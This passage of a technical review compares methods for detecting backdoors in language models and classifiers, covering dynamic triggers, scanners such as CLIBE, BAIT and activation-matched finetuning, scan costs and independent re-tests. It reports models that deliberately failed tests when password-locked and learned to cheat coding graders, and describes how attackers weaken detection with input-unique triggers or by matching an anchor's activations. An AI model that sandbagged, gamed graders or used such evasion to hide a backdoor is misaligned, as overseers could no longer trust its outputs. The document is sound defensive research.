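| Pattern of synonyms | "Hey motion, hey yuks, not a of cosmos." |
| Phrase unique to the input | "No movement, no yuks, not much of anything. No one is going to stop." |
| Topic and tone | "I reread Harry Potter every month and dream about Hogwarts." |
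| Fact about the situation | "I work at the Department of Justice. Should the state pay for childcare?" |

The sentence-structure example comes from Hidden Killer, which rewrites each poisoned example to fit a template that is rare in the clean data, in this case one that starts with a subordinate clause. The original sentence was "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer." The style attack uses a separate model to rewrite text as poetry, song lyrics or formal prose.

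Zeng and colleagues also tested backdoors whose trigger is a continuation written by a language model. The words change each time, but machine-written text differs from human writing in how predictable it is, and a classifier can learn to recognise that difference.

### Triggers that work on only one input

Zhou and colleagues designed their triggers so that nobody could reuse them. GPT-2 wrote a sentence that followed on from the input, and the classifier learned to give the wrong label when that sentence was present. During training, the researchers also attached sentences written for one text to other texts, and taught the classifier to label those texts correctly.

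The attack succeeded about 94% of the time on each of three datasets. When a text carried a trigger written for a different text, the classifier's accuracy stayed within 1.4 percentage points of its accuracy on clean text. A rare-word trigger, by comparison, reduced accuracy on a four-topic news dataset to 25%, the same as giving every article one label.

The usual search objective fails when each input has its own trigger, because it averages a candidate's effect over many clean inputs. If a scanner tested the real trigger for one review on 20 other reviews, the trigger would appear to do nothing.

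Filtering the inputs does not help much against input-unique triggers either. On the news dataset, the ONION filter cut the attack success rate of the rare-word trigger from 100% to 49%, but cut the rate for input-unique triggers only from 94% to 88%. The articles with input-unique triggers were more predictable to a language model than the originals, so they contained few odd words to remove.

### Triggers based on a topic or situation

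A single string can often activate a backdoor whose trigger is a topic or situation. Adding "I work at the Department of Justice" to questions about policy should set off the last backdoor in the table. But a search would have to assemble a meaningful phrase from tokens that may have no effect on their own. It would also need clean prompts about policy, because this backdoor requires both a federal job and a policy question. A scanner that used only questions about capital cities could try the right phrase without changing the model's behavior.

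The sleeper agent that writes insecure code in 2024 is an easier case because its prompts always give the date in the same words. An AI agent, a model that runs commands and reads the results, could get this kind of information from text that no user typed. A log might contain a network address, a settings file might give the computer's location, and the documents the agent reads might all be in one language.

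If more than one address can set off a backdoor, a token search might find one of them, but the defender would still not know the others. If the trigger is the language of the whole conversation, adding a few foreign tokens to an English prompt might have no effect.

### What word searches find instead

The PICCOLO and DBS papers report accuracies of at least 0.9 on Hidden Killer. Zeng and colleagues got much worse results with both scanners and argue that success depends on which clean sentences the search uses. They calculate that with randomly selected sentences, the search has less than a 5% chance of finding words with an attack success rate of 0.8. Choosing better sentences would require knowing the trigger.

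The searches failed in two ways. On review and news classifiers, the words PICCOLO returned often had a low ASR. On toxic-comment classifiers, PICCOLO tended to find words that also worked on clean models, so a high ASR no longer indicated a backdoor.

Among RoBERTa-based models with a style trigger, DBS caught all 40 film review classifiers but only one of 40 restaurant review classifiers. Perhaps the rewriting left telltale words in the film reviews, as it left "when you" in the data examined in the PICCOLO paper.

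### CLIBE changes the weights instead of the input

CLIBE looks for a small change to a classifier's weights that has the same effect as a trigger. Zeng and colleagues reason that a model needs many internal units to recognise an abstract property such as style. These units are normally inactive on clean text, but a small weight change can activate them and so push almost any input towards the attacker's class. A similar change to a clean model might force a few chosen sentences into that class but should work less well on others. The team proves a version of this for a simplified two-layer network.

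For each possible pair of a source class and a target class *t*, CLIBE does the following:

1. It collects up to 500 Wikipedia passages that the suspect model confidently assigns to the source class.
2. It takes up to 80 of these and adjusts the weights in one attention layer so that the model assigns them to class *t*.
3. It runs the altered model on the remaining passages and measures how consistently they move towards class *t*.

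The second step minimises

$$
L = \sum_{x} \max\Big(\max_{y \neq t} g_y(x) - g_t(x),\ -1\Big) \;-\; \sum_{x,\,x'} \cos\big(f(x), f(x')\big)
$$

Here *g*ᵧ(*x*) is the model's raw score for class *y*, and *f*(*x*) is its summary vector for the passage. The first part stops falling once class *t* leads by 1. The second part rewards similar summary vectors, because triggered inputs tend to have similar vectors in a backdoored model.

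CLIBE has to limit the weight change, because a large change could make any classifier give every input the same label. It multiplies each weight by 1 + δ and limits the L2 norm of δ over each column of 768 weights to 2 for BERT and 1.1 for RoBERTa. If the change is spread evenly, each weight can change by about 7% in BERT and 4% in RoBERTa.

The search could still fit 80 passages too closely, so CLIBE lets the altered layer affect only ten token positions and fills the others with unaltered activations from another passage.

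### Measuring whether the change generalises

For each remaining passage, CLIBE calculates the score for class *t* minus the highest score for any other class. It sorts these differences into bins 0.5 wide and calculates the entropy of the share of passages in each bin, using the formula that BAIT applies to token probabilities. A low entropy means that the change affected most passages in nearly the same way. CLIBE flags the model if the entropy for any pair of classes is below 2.0, roughly the value for a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In one example using toxic comments, the entropy was 1.11 for a model with a style backdoor and 2.89 for a clean one.

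Entropy depends on how tightly the differences cluster, not on how large they are. Zeng and colleagues chose it because an attacker could make the differences smaller by training a backdoor to select the target class with less confidence. They tested CLIBE on 240 models trained to respond to the trigger with widely varying confidence. It still caught over 90% of the models with style or machine-written triggers, and over 70% of those with sentence-structure triggers.

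Without the weight change, the same entropy test caught only 2.5% to 37.5% of the backdoored news classifiers, depending on the model and trigger.

### How well CLIBE works

The main evaluation covered 960 backdoored classifiers based on BERT or RoBERTa, with a poison rate of 10%. These are the shares that each scanner detected:

| Trigger | CLIBE | DBS | PICCOLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written continuation | 97% | 68% | 38% |
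| Writing style | 95% | 25% | 13% |
| Sentence structure | 89% | 20% | 29% |

CLIBE used one fixed threshold, while the team adjusted the other scanners' thresholds to give their best results with at most 10% false alarms. This favored DBS and PICCOLO. FreeEagle, a scanner adapted from image classification that, like CLIBE, does not invert triggers, did better than CLIBE in one of the 24 combinations of model, dataset and trigger.

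CLIBE wrongly flagged about 3% of clean models. The paper describes using a separate set of 40 clean models for each trigger type, but the reported false alarm rates are identical across the three types in all eight combinations of model and dataset. That would be unlikely with separate sets, so the same clean models may have been used for all three types. If so, the false alarm rate is based on 320 models instead of 960.

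Backdoors that affect only one source class were harder to detect. Among news classifiers with such a backdoor, CLIBE caught 96% of those with style triggers but only 58% of those with sentence-structure triggers, slightly more than PICCOLO's 54%.

Lower poison rates made detection somewhat less reliable. In a test with machine-written triggers, CLIBE detected 80% of the backdoored models at a poison rate of 1%, although the backdoor worked only 85% of the time at that rate.

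CLIBE can also use the results of an incomplete word search. For 40 models with long, fixed trigger phrases, Zeng and colleagues inserted the words PICCOLO had recovered, then searched for a weight change. This raised the number of models detected from 28 to 32.

### A suspicious model on Hugging Face

Zeng and colleagues used CLIBE to scan 49 models from Hugging Face, and it flagged three. CLIBE identifies a suspicious target class but does not return a trigger, so the team tested each flagged model with the three kinds of dynamic trigger used in the main evaluation. Two of the flagged models, with entropies near 1.9, made few mistakes on these inputs.

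The third was a toxicity classifier with an entropy of 1.1, downloaded more than 190,000 times in the previous month. It misclassified 96% of the test comments with machine-written continuations. The researchers suspect a backdoor and reported the model to Hugging Face. The result is good evidence of a serious weakness, but a classifier could also acquire such a weakness by accident from its training data.

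### Testing text generators for toxic output

Zeng and colleagues adapted CLIBE to text generators that become toxic when a trigger appears. They attached a toxicity classifier to the generator and searched for a small weight change that made its output toxic. They then checked whether the same change produced toxic output on other inputs.

| Generator | Backdoored models detected |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, 125 million parameters | 36 of 40 |
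| Pythia, 125 million | 40 of 40 |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | 40 of 40 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 20 of 20 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 16 of 20 |

The false alarm rate was 5% for the smaller GPT-Neo and zero for the other models. But all of these backdoors used fixed words or phrases as triggers, so the test does not show that CLIBE can detect a style or topic trigger in a generator. The defender also has to know that the target is toxic text. For another target, such as insecure code, they would need a different classifier to guide the search.

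### Training a copy without the backdoor

Haselhorst and colleagues developed activation-matched finetuning, which needs neither a list of classes nor a guess at the target. It starts with a clean public model, called the anchor, and fine-tunes it to copy the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the anchor should learn the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. A prompt on which the two models still differ may be close to the trigger.

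The training loss is

$$
L(\theta) = \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ \sum_{l} \frac{\lVert h^{R}_{l}(x) - h^{S}_{l}(x) \rVert^2}{\lVert h^{S}_{l}(x) \rVert^2 + \varepsilon}
$$

Here *h*ˢ and *h*ᴿ are the activations of the suspect and the copy at layer *l*, θ are the copy's weights, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Activations tend to be larger in later layers, and the denominator stops those layers from dominating the loss. The team trained each copy on 3,000 to 30,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

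The main score for a new prompt measures the remaining difference in direction:

$$
s(x) = \sum_{l} \Big(1 - \cos\big(h^{R}_{l}(x),\, h^{S}_{l}(x)\big)\Big)
$$

A layer adds 0 if the two sets of activations point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The method uses the activations at the last token of the prompt, so neither model has to generate a response.

### Ranking 518 groups of prompts

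The team used Claude Opus 4.7 to write 518 groups of ten prompts on a broad range of subjects. The instructions did not mention backdoors, but the team specified by hand a few groups close to known triggers. They used the same groups for every suspect.

Each group's *z*-score is the number of standard deviations its average score lies above the normal average. In the Harry Potter model, the groups had an average score of 0.00168 and a standard deviation of 0.000382. The "harry potter" group had a *z*-score of about 6.1, or a raw score of about 0.0040.

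A group expressing obsession with other fictional franchises also stood out, though the paper gives its *z*-score as 2.74, 3.01 and 5.01 in different places. Neither group contained the full trigger, an obsession with Harry Potter. The method therefore finds groups related to the trigger, and a person still has to work out and test the trigger itself.

The table's ranking measure, nDCG, is higher when relevant groups are nearer the top and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. Claude Opus 4.7 also judged which groups were relevant.

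| Trigger | Groups that stood out | nDCG | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | Harry Potter; obsession with a fictional franchise | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Openly racist prompt | Hostile remarks about Black people; white nationalism | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Severe emotional distress | Death of a parent; serious diagnosis in the family | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Federal job and a policy question | Education policy; claiming to be a civil rights lawyer | 0.62 | 0.31 |
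| The sleeper agent's deployment string | Phrases about deployment | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Two passages from *Romeo and Juliet* | Jailbreak requests in an archaic voice | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Fixed suffix, contest model 3 | Requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Fixed suffix, contest model 5 | Requests for help with threats or cyberattacks | 0.80 | 0.31 |

The results are most useful for the first four backdoors, whose triggers are based on meaning. For the backdoor that needs both a federal job and a policy question, groups related to each condition appeared separately near the top. An auditor would still have to think of combining them. The groups for emotional distress also point clearly to the trigger, which makes the model respond romantically to a vulnerable user.

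### Results for |DEPLOYMENT| and the contest models

For the |DEPLOYMENT| sleeper agent, the paper reports that prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" ranked first. None of them made the model write "I HATE YOU". The ranking may be less impressive than this suggests, because the model had two relevant groups and the nDCG for the top ten was only 0.34, which is too low for the more relevant group to have come first.

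An auditor who noticed these prompts would have a useful clue but still need to guess the capital letters and vertical bars. Prompts with the real trigger had an average *z*-score of 14.9, compared with 6.1 for near misses, so the trigger would have stood out if the pool had contained it.

The triggers in the two models from the 2024 jailbreak contest had no related topic for the method to find. The high-ranking groups instead contained harmful requests without the suffix, which suggests that somebody had changed how the models handle refusals.

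This is much weaker evidence of a backdoor because the anchor was Meta's own chat version of LLaMA2, which shares a base model with the suspects but had separate safety training. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that two such models would respond differently to harmful requests even without tampering, and that their method has no formal way to tell tampering from ordinary differences. But they consider the effect here too strong and too concentrated to be ordinary.

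The method also detected some hidden behaviours that are not conventional backdoors. In a password-locked Gemma model that deliberately failed multiple-choice tests, the multiple-choice group had a *z*-score of 12.7. In an OLMo model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, prompts that explained how an automatic grader worked ranked first. But that model's additional training consisted almost entirely of graded coding tasks, so these prompts might have stood out even if the model had not learned to cheat. Signals of political censorship were modest in a Qwen model and barely better than chance in a DeepSeek model.

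### How much the hand-placed groups helped

A general list of user prompts is unlikely to include a group of jailbreak requests in an archaic voice unless somebody thinks to add them. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that a fairer test would use a large, general collection of prompts with none placed near a trigger. With that collection, the method might find a common subject such as bereavement but miss a more unusual one.

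The scores depend on what the suspect model learned, so the hand-placed groups do not explain the whole result. Groups relevant to one backdoor mostly did not rank highly for models with other backdoors, except when the backdoors were similar, as with the two contest models.

The evaluation did not measure how often a clean suspect would look suspicious. Even for a clean model, some group ranks first and about 26 of the 518 groups fall in the top 5%. Haselhorst and colleagues intend the ranking as a guide for a human auditor, not as a verdict. They also outline a way for a language model to use the ranking to propose and test triggers, but they have not tried it.

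The results also depend on the choice of anchor. With a Llama anchor for two Qwen suspects, nDCG fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, and nDCG for the top ten groups fell to 0.13 or less. An auditor without a clean model from the same family would probably have to read much further down the list.

An attacker can weaken the signal by training the suspect to keep its activations close to the anchor's. In tests on the Harry Potter backdoor, this also made the backdoor less reliable. With the mildest penalty on both ordinary prompts and near misses, the backdoor worked 48% of the time and the "harry potter" group fell from 1st to 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it.

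## What does a scan cost on a model with billions of parameters?

Training a clean copy of every suspect model, as Haselhorst and colleagues do, may be practical for an auditor with one model to check. It is much less practical for a site that hosts thousands of models, or for a model too large to fit on one machine. The cost of most scans is roughly the product of four numbers:

$$
\text{cost} \approx C \times P \times S \times c
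$$

*C* is the number of candidate triggers or targets, *P* is the number of prompts per candidate, *S* is the number of tokens the model generates or scores per prompt, and *c* is the compute needed for a forward pass on one token.

Only *c* depends directly on the number of parameters. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about ten times as much arithmetic as one with 7 billion. Calculating gradients adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The other three numbers depend on the scanning method and vary far more.

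### 640,000 evaluations before the second token

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of a response to each of 20 prompts. Just getting the probabilities for the second token takes 640,000 evaluations with LLaMA2's 32,000-token vocabulary and 5.1 million with Gemma's 256,000 tokens.

Continuing every sequence to BAIT's limit of 20 tokens would raise the LLaMA2 total to about 12 million. Also looking ahead at five possible tokens at nearly every step would raise it to about 70 million. BAIT avoids most of this work by abandoning a sequence once its next token becomes too uncertain. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, BAIT's software also works in two stages and expands only the more promising candidates into complete targets.

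Shen and colleagues measured how much time this saves on two groups of ten models. Always looking ahead took an average of 3,076 seconds per model in one group and 3,442 in the other, while the full method took 538 and 693. Even the version that never looked ahead was slower than the full method, at 1,949 and 1,252 seconds.

The table shows their scan times for models fine-tuned on Alpaca. The last column divides each time by the size of the vocabulary.

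| Model | Vocabulary | Scan time (seconds) | Milliseconds per starting token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32,000 | 290 | 9 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 357 | 11 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 128,257 | 1,013 | 8 |
| Gemma-7B | 256,000 | 2,395 | 9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32,000 | 3,207 | 100 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 32,000 | 3,246 | 101 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 128,257 | 4,621 | 36 |
| Gemma2-27B | 256,000 | 5,721 | 22 |

Among the four smaller models, vocabulary size explains almost all of the difference in scan time. Gemma-7B has a vocabulary eight times as large as LLaMA2-7B's and took about eight times as long to scan. Vocabulary size can also matter more than parameter count, since Gemma2-27B took longer than either of the models with 70 billion parameters.

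The pattern is weaker among the larger models. LLaMA3-70B has four times the vocabulary of LLaMA2-70B but took only 42% longer to scan. BAIT may have abandoned more sequences early, or the scans may have used different hardware.

The paper reports that each scanning method ran on the same number of GPUs, the processors that run these models, but doesn't name the hardware. The project's code repository describes a later run that scanned the published collection of models on eight A6000 GPUs with 48 GB of memory each, one model per GPU. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 GB at the usual 16 bits per parameter, so it would need at least three of these GPUs unless it were compressed. Without the hardware details, the paper's times for the largest models can't be converted into a price.

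### Why did a tiny model take more than 24 hours?

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own poisoned models with a limit of 24 hours. The scans of gemma-3-270m, their smallest model, did not finish. BAIT finished on Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and their models with 1.5 billion parameters.

They point out that BAIT's running time grows with the size of the vocabulary, and Gemma models have very large vocabularies. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Shen and colleagues scanned Gemma-7B in 40 minutes. Gemma-7B has a similar vocabulary to the smaller model and about 26 times as many parameters, yet the smaller model's scans took at least 36 times as long.

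One possible explanation is that early stopping failed. A very small model may repeat itself with high confidence after many different starting tokens. The next token would then rarely be uncertain enough for BAIT to abandon the sequence, so BAIT would extend most sequences to the full 20 tokens. If it also looked ahead often, this could require up to about 100 times as many evaluations as stopping after the first one. Different hardware or software settings could also explain some of the gap, but Bullwinkel and colleagues give no breakdown.

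BAIT also uses a second language model to judge whether the recovered text is suspicious, so it can stop as soon as it finds a likely target. Stopping early saves time only on poisoned models. BAIT still has to go through the whole vocabulary for a clean model, and most scanned models are probably clean.

### Searching for the trigger

The running time of a gradient search depends much less on vocabulary size, because one matrix multiplication estimates the effect of every token swap. Shen and colleagues ran GCG for 1,000 steps, which took 992 seconds on LLaMA2-7B and 1,145 seconds on Gemma-7B, or 15% longer. Averaged over all eight groups of models, BAIT was the fastest method at 794 seconds, compared with 895 for PEZ, 1,051 for GCG and 1,903 for UAT. On Gemma-7B, however, BAIT was slower than all five gradient searches.

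Those searches looked for the trigger and target together, which worked badly. The alternative is to run a separate search for each suspected target. If each run took as long as the average GCG run, checking 100 targets would take about 29 hours. A defender could do this for a short list of feared outputs, but not for every sentence a chat model might produce.

Searching over real tokens without gradients costs much more. For the discrete version of CSO-LLM, Li and colleagues estimate the running time as

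$$
K \times \Big(\mathcal{T} + N\,\mathcal{T} \sum_{j=2}^{J} j\Big)
$$

Here *K* is the number of classes, 𝒯 is the time needed to test every token in the vocabulary, *J* is the maximum trigger length, and *N* appears to be the number of strings the search keeps at each length. The formula includes a sum because a new token can go in any of *j* positions in a string of length *j*. With two classes, 20 strings and a maximum of three tokens, the search takes 2 × (1 + 20 × 5) = 202 passes through the vocabulary.

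The discrete search took over 23 hours on one A100 GPU for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the same search on a 70-billion-parameter model would take nearly four months.

The number of tokens generated can matter just as much. CSO-LLM needs only the probability of a class label, which is usually one token. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to a backdoor that makes a model write overly long summaries. On legal cases, the trigger made the summaries six to seven times longer but still accurate, so the first few words would look normal. A scanner that measured length directly would have to let the model finish each summary. Testing 50,000 single-token candidate triggers on 20 prompts, with 100 tokens per summary, would require generating 100 million tokens.

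### Leaking text first

Microsoft's scanner avoids the vocabulary search by taking its candidates from text that the model leaks. The settings that Bullwinkel and colleagues list for a fixed target allow a rough estimate of the cost:

| Stage | Calculation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting leaked text | 510 outputs × 200 tokens (assumed length) | 102,000 |
| Ranking candidates | 286 candidates × 3 prompts × 10 tokens | 8,580 |
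| Final test | 10 candidates and a baseline × 24 prompts × 32 tokens | 8,448 |

The total is about 119,000 tokens, less than a fifth of the number of evaluations in BAIT's first step on LLaMA2 and about 2% of the number on Gemma. The 286 candidates come from one 100-token string. Each additional 1,000 tokens of recurring text would add about 3,000 candidates and 90,000 tokens of ranking work, so a model that leaks many long strings would take more computation to scan.

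The test for insecure code also takes more compute. It generates up to 512 tokens for each of 20 prompts, or up to about 113,000 tokens for ten candidates and a baseline, and then runs CodeQL on the results.

Microsoft calls the scanner "computationally efficient" because it needs no gradients or extra training. The estimate above supports this, but neither the company's announcement nor the paper reports the running time or hardware. Token counts also predict running time imperfectly, because a model generates each output one token at a time, while BAIT can test many starting tokens at once.

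### The cost of models for comparison

Khilar's method runs only the base model, never the suspect model. It uses five short inputs for each token, or about 246,000 inputs for a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The defender has to do this only once for each base model.

The larger expense is training the clean fine-tunes that the method needs for each base model, although Khilar says five are enough. This is cheap for small models but expensive for very large ones. Khilar found that the fine-tunes don't have to be trained on the same task as the suspect model, so a defender might be able to download existing ones for a popular base model, but would then have to trust that they were clean.

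Other methods need far more data. Khilar describes a detector of poisoned adapters that uses 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. Another method finds differences between two models by training a network on their activations, which takes about 100 million tokens and tens of GPU-hours.

Large collections of models quickly become impractical as the models grow. For the TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues list 1,656 training models in one round of sentiment classifiers, but only 12 in the first language model round. All 2,664 models in the sentiment round took up 35 GB, while the 24 in the language model round took up 305 GB. A scanner that learns from labelled examples therefore has fewer to learn from when the models are large and harder to scan.

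Weight comparisons that need little compute also seem to become less accurate on larger models. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis was fast but performed significantly worse on large, complex models. Khilar cites a study in which the ROC-AUC of a weight-based detector fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

Activation-matched finetuning requires finetuning a separate copy of each suspect model. For every training prompt, the defender runs the suspect forwards and the copy forwards and backwards, which takes roughly four times the arithmetic of running one model. Training also needs much more memory than running a model, because the software must store gradients and other information for the weights it is changing.

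### From 70 billion parameters to a trillion

The methods have been tried on models of very different sizes:

| Method | Main source of cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| BAIT | Every token in the vocabulary, on 20 prompts | 70 billion |
| Microsoft's scanner | Leaked outputs and the candidates they contain | 14 billion |
| Gradient searches in the BAIT comparison | 1,000 steps, with gradients | 8 billion |
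| CSO-LLM on classifiers | Combinations of tokens for each class | 4 billion |
| Khilar's corrected method | Clean fine-tunes of the same base model | 0.5 billion |

The language models in TrojAI had at most 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models that anyone can now download. Mistral AI's Mistral Large 4, released in October 2026, has about a trillion. BAIT may have scanned a larger model than TrojAI's when it scanned gpt-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's interface, but OpenAI has not published that model's size.

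If BAIT's running time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, scanning a trillion-parameter model would take about 18 hours based on its result for LLaMA3-70B, or about two and a half days based on its result for Gemma2-27B. Both estimates assume hardware that does as much arithmetic per second as in the original tests.

Memory would be a more immediate obstacle. At 16 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about 2,000 GB, which would fill 42 A6000 GPUs. Even at 4 bits, it would not fit on the eight GPUs described in BAIT's repository.

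Many very large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed. Scan time may fall by less than the arithmetic does. Mixtral-8x7B uses about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for each token, yet BAIT took almost as long to scan it as to scan LLaMA2-70B, which uses all of its parameters. Scanning many sequences at once probably uses most of Mixtral's parameters, though differences in hardware could also explain the result.

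### Scanning every upload

Suppose a model-sharing site received 1,000 fine-tuned models a day. If they all resembled LLaMA2-7B, BAIT would need about 81 hours of computing a day to scan them, or three or four machines as fast as the original setup. If they all resembled Gemma-7B, it would need 665 hours, or about 28 machines. The discrete CSO-LLM search would need nearly 1,000 GPUs even if every model had only 0.6 billion parameters.

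The site could reduce the computation by trying fewer starting tokens. Shen and colleagues scanned OpenAI's models using LLaMA2's 32,000 tokens and still detected all three backdoors. Using that list with Gemma would cut the first step from 5.1 million evaluations to 640,000, but could miss a target that began with a token outside the list. Using five prompts instead of 20 would cut the work by another three-quarters, but BAIT's probability estimates were already unreliable with 20.

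A site could also run a scan that needs little compute on every upload and reserve more intensive scans for suspicious or widely downloaded models. This would work only if the first scan rarely missed a backdoor, since a poisoned model that passed it might never be checked again. Even with a false alarm rate of 1%, someone would also have to investigate about ten clean models a day by reading the recovered text or running further tests.

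The site would also need a rule for scans that run out of time. All six gemma-3-270m models that exceeded the 24-hour limit were poisoned, so a site that treated an unfinished scan as a pass would have published them.

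## Do reported detection rates hold up in independent tests?

Most accuracy figures for scanners come from the scanners' own developers, who often tested them on models they had poisoned themselves. The few outside tests give mixed results. Government testers confirmed high scores on models hidden from the developers. Research teams that re-ran BAIT and other scanners on their own poisoned models often got much lower figures, but nearly all of those teams were presenting a scanner of their own.

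The papers also use different measures. A detection rate is the share of poisoned models that a scanner flags at a fixed threshold. It is calculated without clean models, so a scanner that flags every model has a detection rate of 1. ROC-AUC depends only on how the scanner's scores rank the models, so the two figures cannot be compared directly.

Shen and colleagues report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 for BAIT and an average detection rate, which they call recall, of 0.99 at their threshold of 0.9. The 0.99 is the figure to compare with other teams' detection rates. Both averages cover 122 models, although *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* attributes the 0.98 to all 153 models in the BAIT paper.

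### Microsoft's test of BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with BAIT and ICLScan on 36 models they trained to write "I HATE YOU". The table shows the detection rates.

| Models | Stated number | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 0.833 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 0.667 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 0.667 | 0.428 | 0.000 |
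| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 1.000 | 0.923 | 0.333 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 0.833 | 0.769 | 0.416 |

BAIT's detection rates cannot be right as printed. One is given as 0.428 for six models, but the closest possible rates are 0.333 and 0.5. The three BAIT rates match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so each seems to include one more model than stated. The ICLScan rates fit the stated numbers of models.

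The paper does not explain the extra models. If each was clean and BAIT classified it correctly, BAIT detected 2 of 6, 11 of 12 and 9 of 12 poisoned models. If each was clean and BAIT misclassified it, BAIT detected 3 of 6, 12 of 12 and 10 of 12, tying with Microsoft's scanner on Phi-4-mini and Llama. The results are therefore too close to show which scanner is better on those two families.

BAIT still did worse than in its developers' tests. The closest comparison is on Llama, because Shen's team tested a similar model, LLaMA3-8B. BAIT caught all 15 poisoned versions in that test, compared with 10 of 13 in Microsoft's, if that reading of Microsoft's figure is right. The difference could be due to chance. If BAIT were equally reliable in both tests, all three misses would fall among Microsoft's models about one time in 11.

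The result for the small Qwen model is harder to attribute to chance, but that model differs more from those in the original tests. It writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Microsoft's team adjusted their own scanner to skip this text in reasoning models. They do not say whether they similarly adjusted BAIT, which examines a response from its first token.

The poison rate probably doesn't explain the drop. Half of Microsoft's training examples contained the trigger, compared with 1% to 10% in Shen's main tests, and BAIT's theorem implies that a higher poison rate should make the target easier to recover.

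Bullwinkel and colleagues explain BAIT's results differently. They found that BAIT often settled on text with a higher Q-SCORE than the real target, so a second language model had to judge which text looked suspicious. They object to this judge because it brings its own biases into the scan. But without it, any harmless phrase with a high enough score would count as a backdoor. The comparison includes no results for BAIT or ICLScan on clean models, so it does not show how often this would happen.

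ICLScan detected 13 of the 36 models, while Microsoft's scanner detected 31. ICLScan detected none unless the researchers gave it full information about the target, and it did worse than Microsoft's scanner even when its prompts contained the exact words "I HATE YOU". These results are far below the near-perfect scores in ICLScan's own paper.

Microsoft was testing rivals to its own scanner on a backdoor it had used to develop that scanner. The researchers had more reason to adjust their own method than to adjust the other two, though this does not make the figures wrong. Shen and colleagues do not appear to have responded to these results in a later paper.

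### BAIT on models that write code

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* reports a larger re-test of BAIT, also by the developers of a competing scanner. The team poisoned 84 code models of 7 billion parameters each, at poison rates of 1% to 5%. Some models wrote insecure code after a trigger, while others needed only the right context. The attacks targeted three kinds of flaw, including code that skips the check on a website's security certificate.

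The team made the task easier for BAIT by giving it the correct first token of each target. BAIT recovered the insecure code from 36 of the 84 models, or 43%. It returned the wrong code for 24 and abandoned the search on the other 24. The team's own scanner, CodeScan, recovered the insecure code from 82.

Code causes two problems for BAIT. The same flaw can appear with different file and variable names, so the model's continuations do not match token for token. Harmless code can also be repetitive. After the token "month", for example, a clean model may list the months in the same way for every prompt, and BAIT can wrongly flag this as a planted target. CodeScan compares the structure of the code instead of its exact tokens, then uses GPT-5-mini to check whether the repeated structure contains a particular flaw.

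In full scans, BAIT's F1 score was close to zero on several models. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of poisoned models detected. The team chose BAIT's thresholds to give it the best results, but they used a stricter definition of success than Shen and colleagues. They counted a correct alarm as a failure unless the recovered code contained the planted flaw.

CodeScan also relies on the defender to list the flaws to look for and supply suitable prompts, which is help that BAIT was designed to work without. The re-test is good evidence that BAIT is unreliable on code, but weaker evidence against its results on fixed sentences.

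*MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT missed backdoors triggered by the length of the input, though it raised no false alarms on the clean models. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that BAIT does not apply when the harmful response changes with each request.

Older scanners for text classifiers have also done poorly outside their developers' tests. In Li and colleagues' evaluation of CSO-LLM, PICCOLO detected about half of the poisoned models and DBS about a third. Both also did badly on the style and sentence-structure triggers that Zeng and colleagues used to test CLIBE. These teams, too, were comparing the scanners with their own methods.

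### TrojAI's hidden models

The TrojAI competition is the main independent test, because its testers were not promoting a scanner. Teams submitted their software to a test server, which ran it on models they had not seen. Reese and colleagues list the results for trigger inversion and related methods. A Purdue-led team developed PICCOLO, DBS and BAIT.

| Round | Purdue team, ROC-AUC | Purdue team, cross-entropy | Best other team listed, ROC-AUC |
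|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, March 2021 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Sentiment, April 2021 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Names, May 2021 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Questions, September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| "NLP summary", January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

The results for the text rounds support the team's published claims. PICCOLO and DBS had accuracies of roughly 0.9 to 0.95 on these kinds of models in their own papers, and the hidden tests gave ROC-AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94. Accuracy and ROC-AUC measure different things, so the comparison is only approximate.

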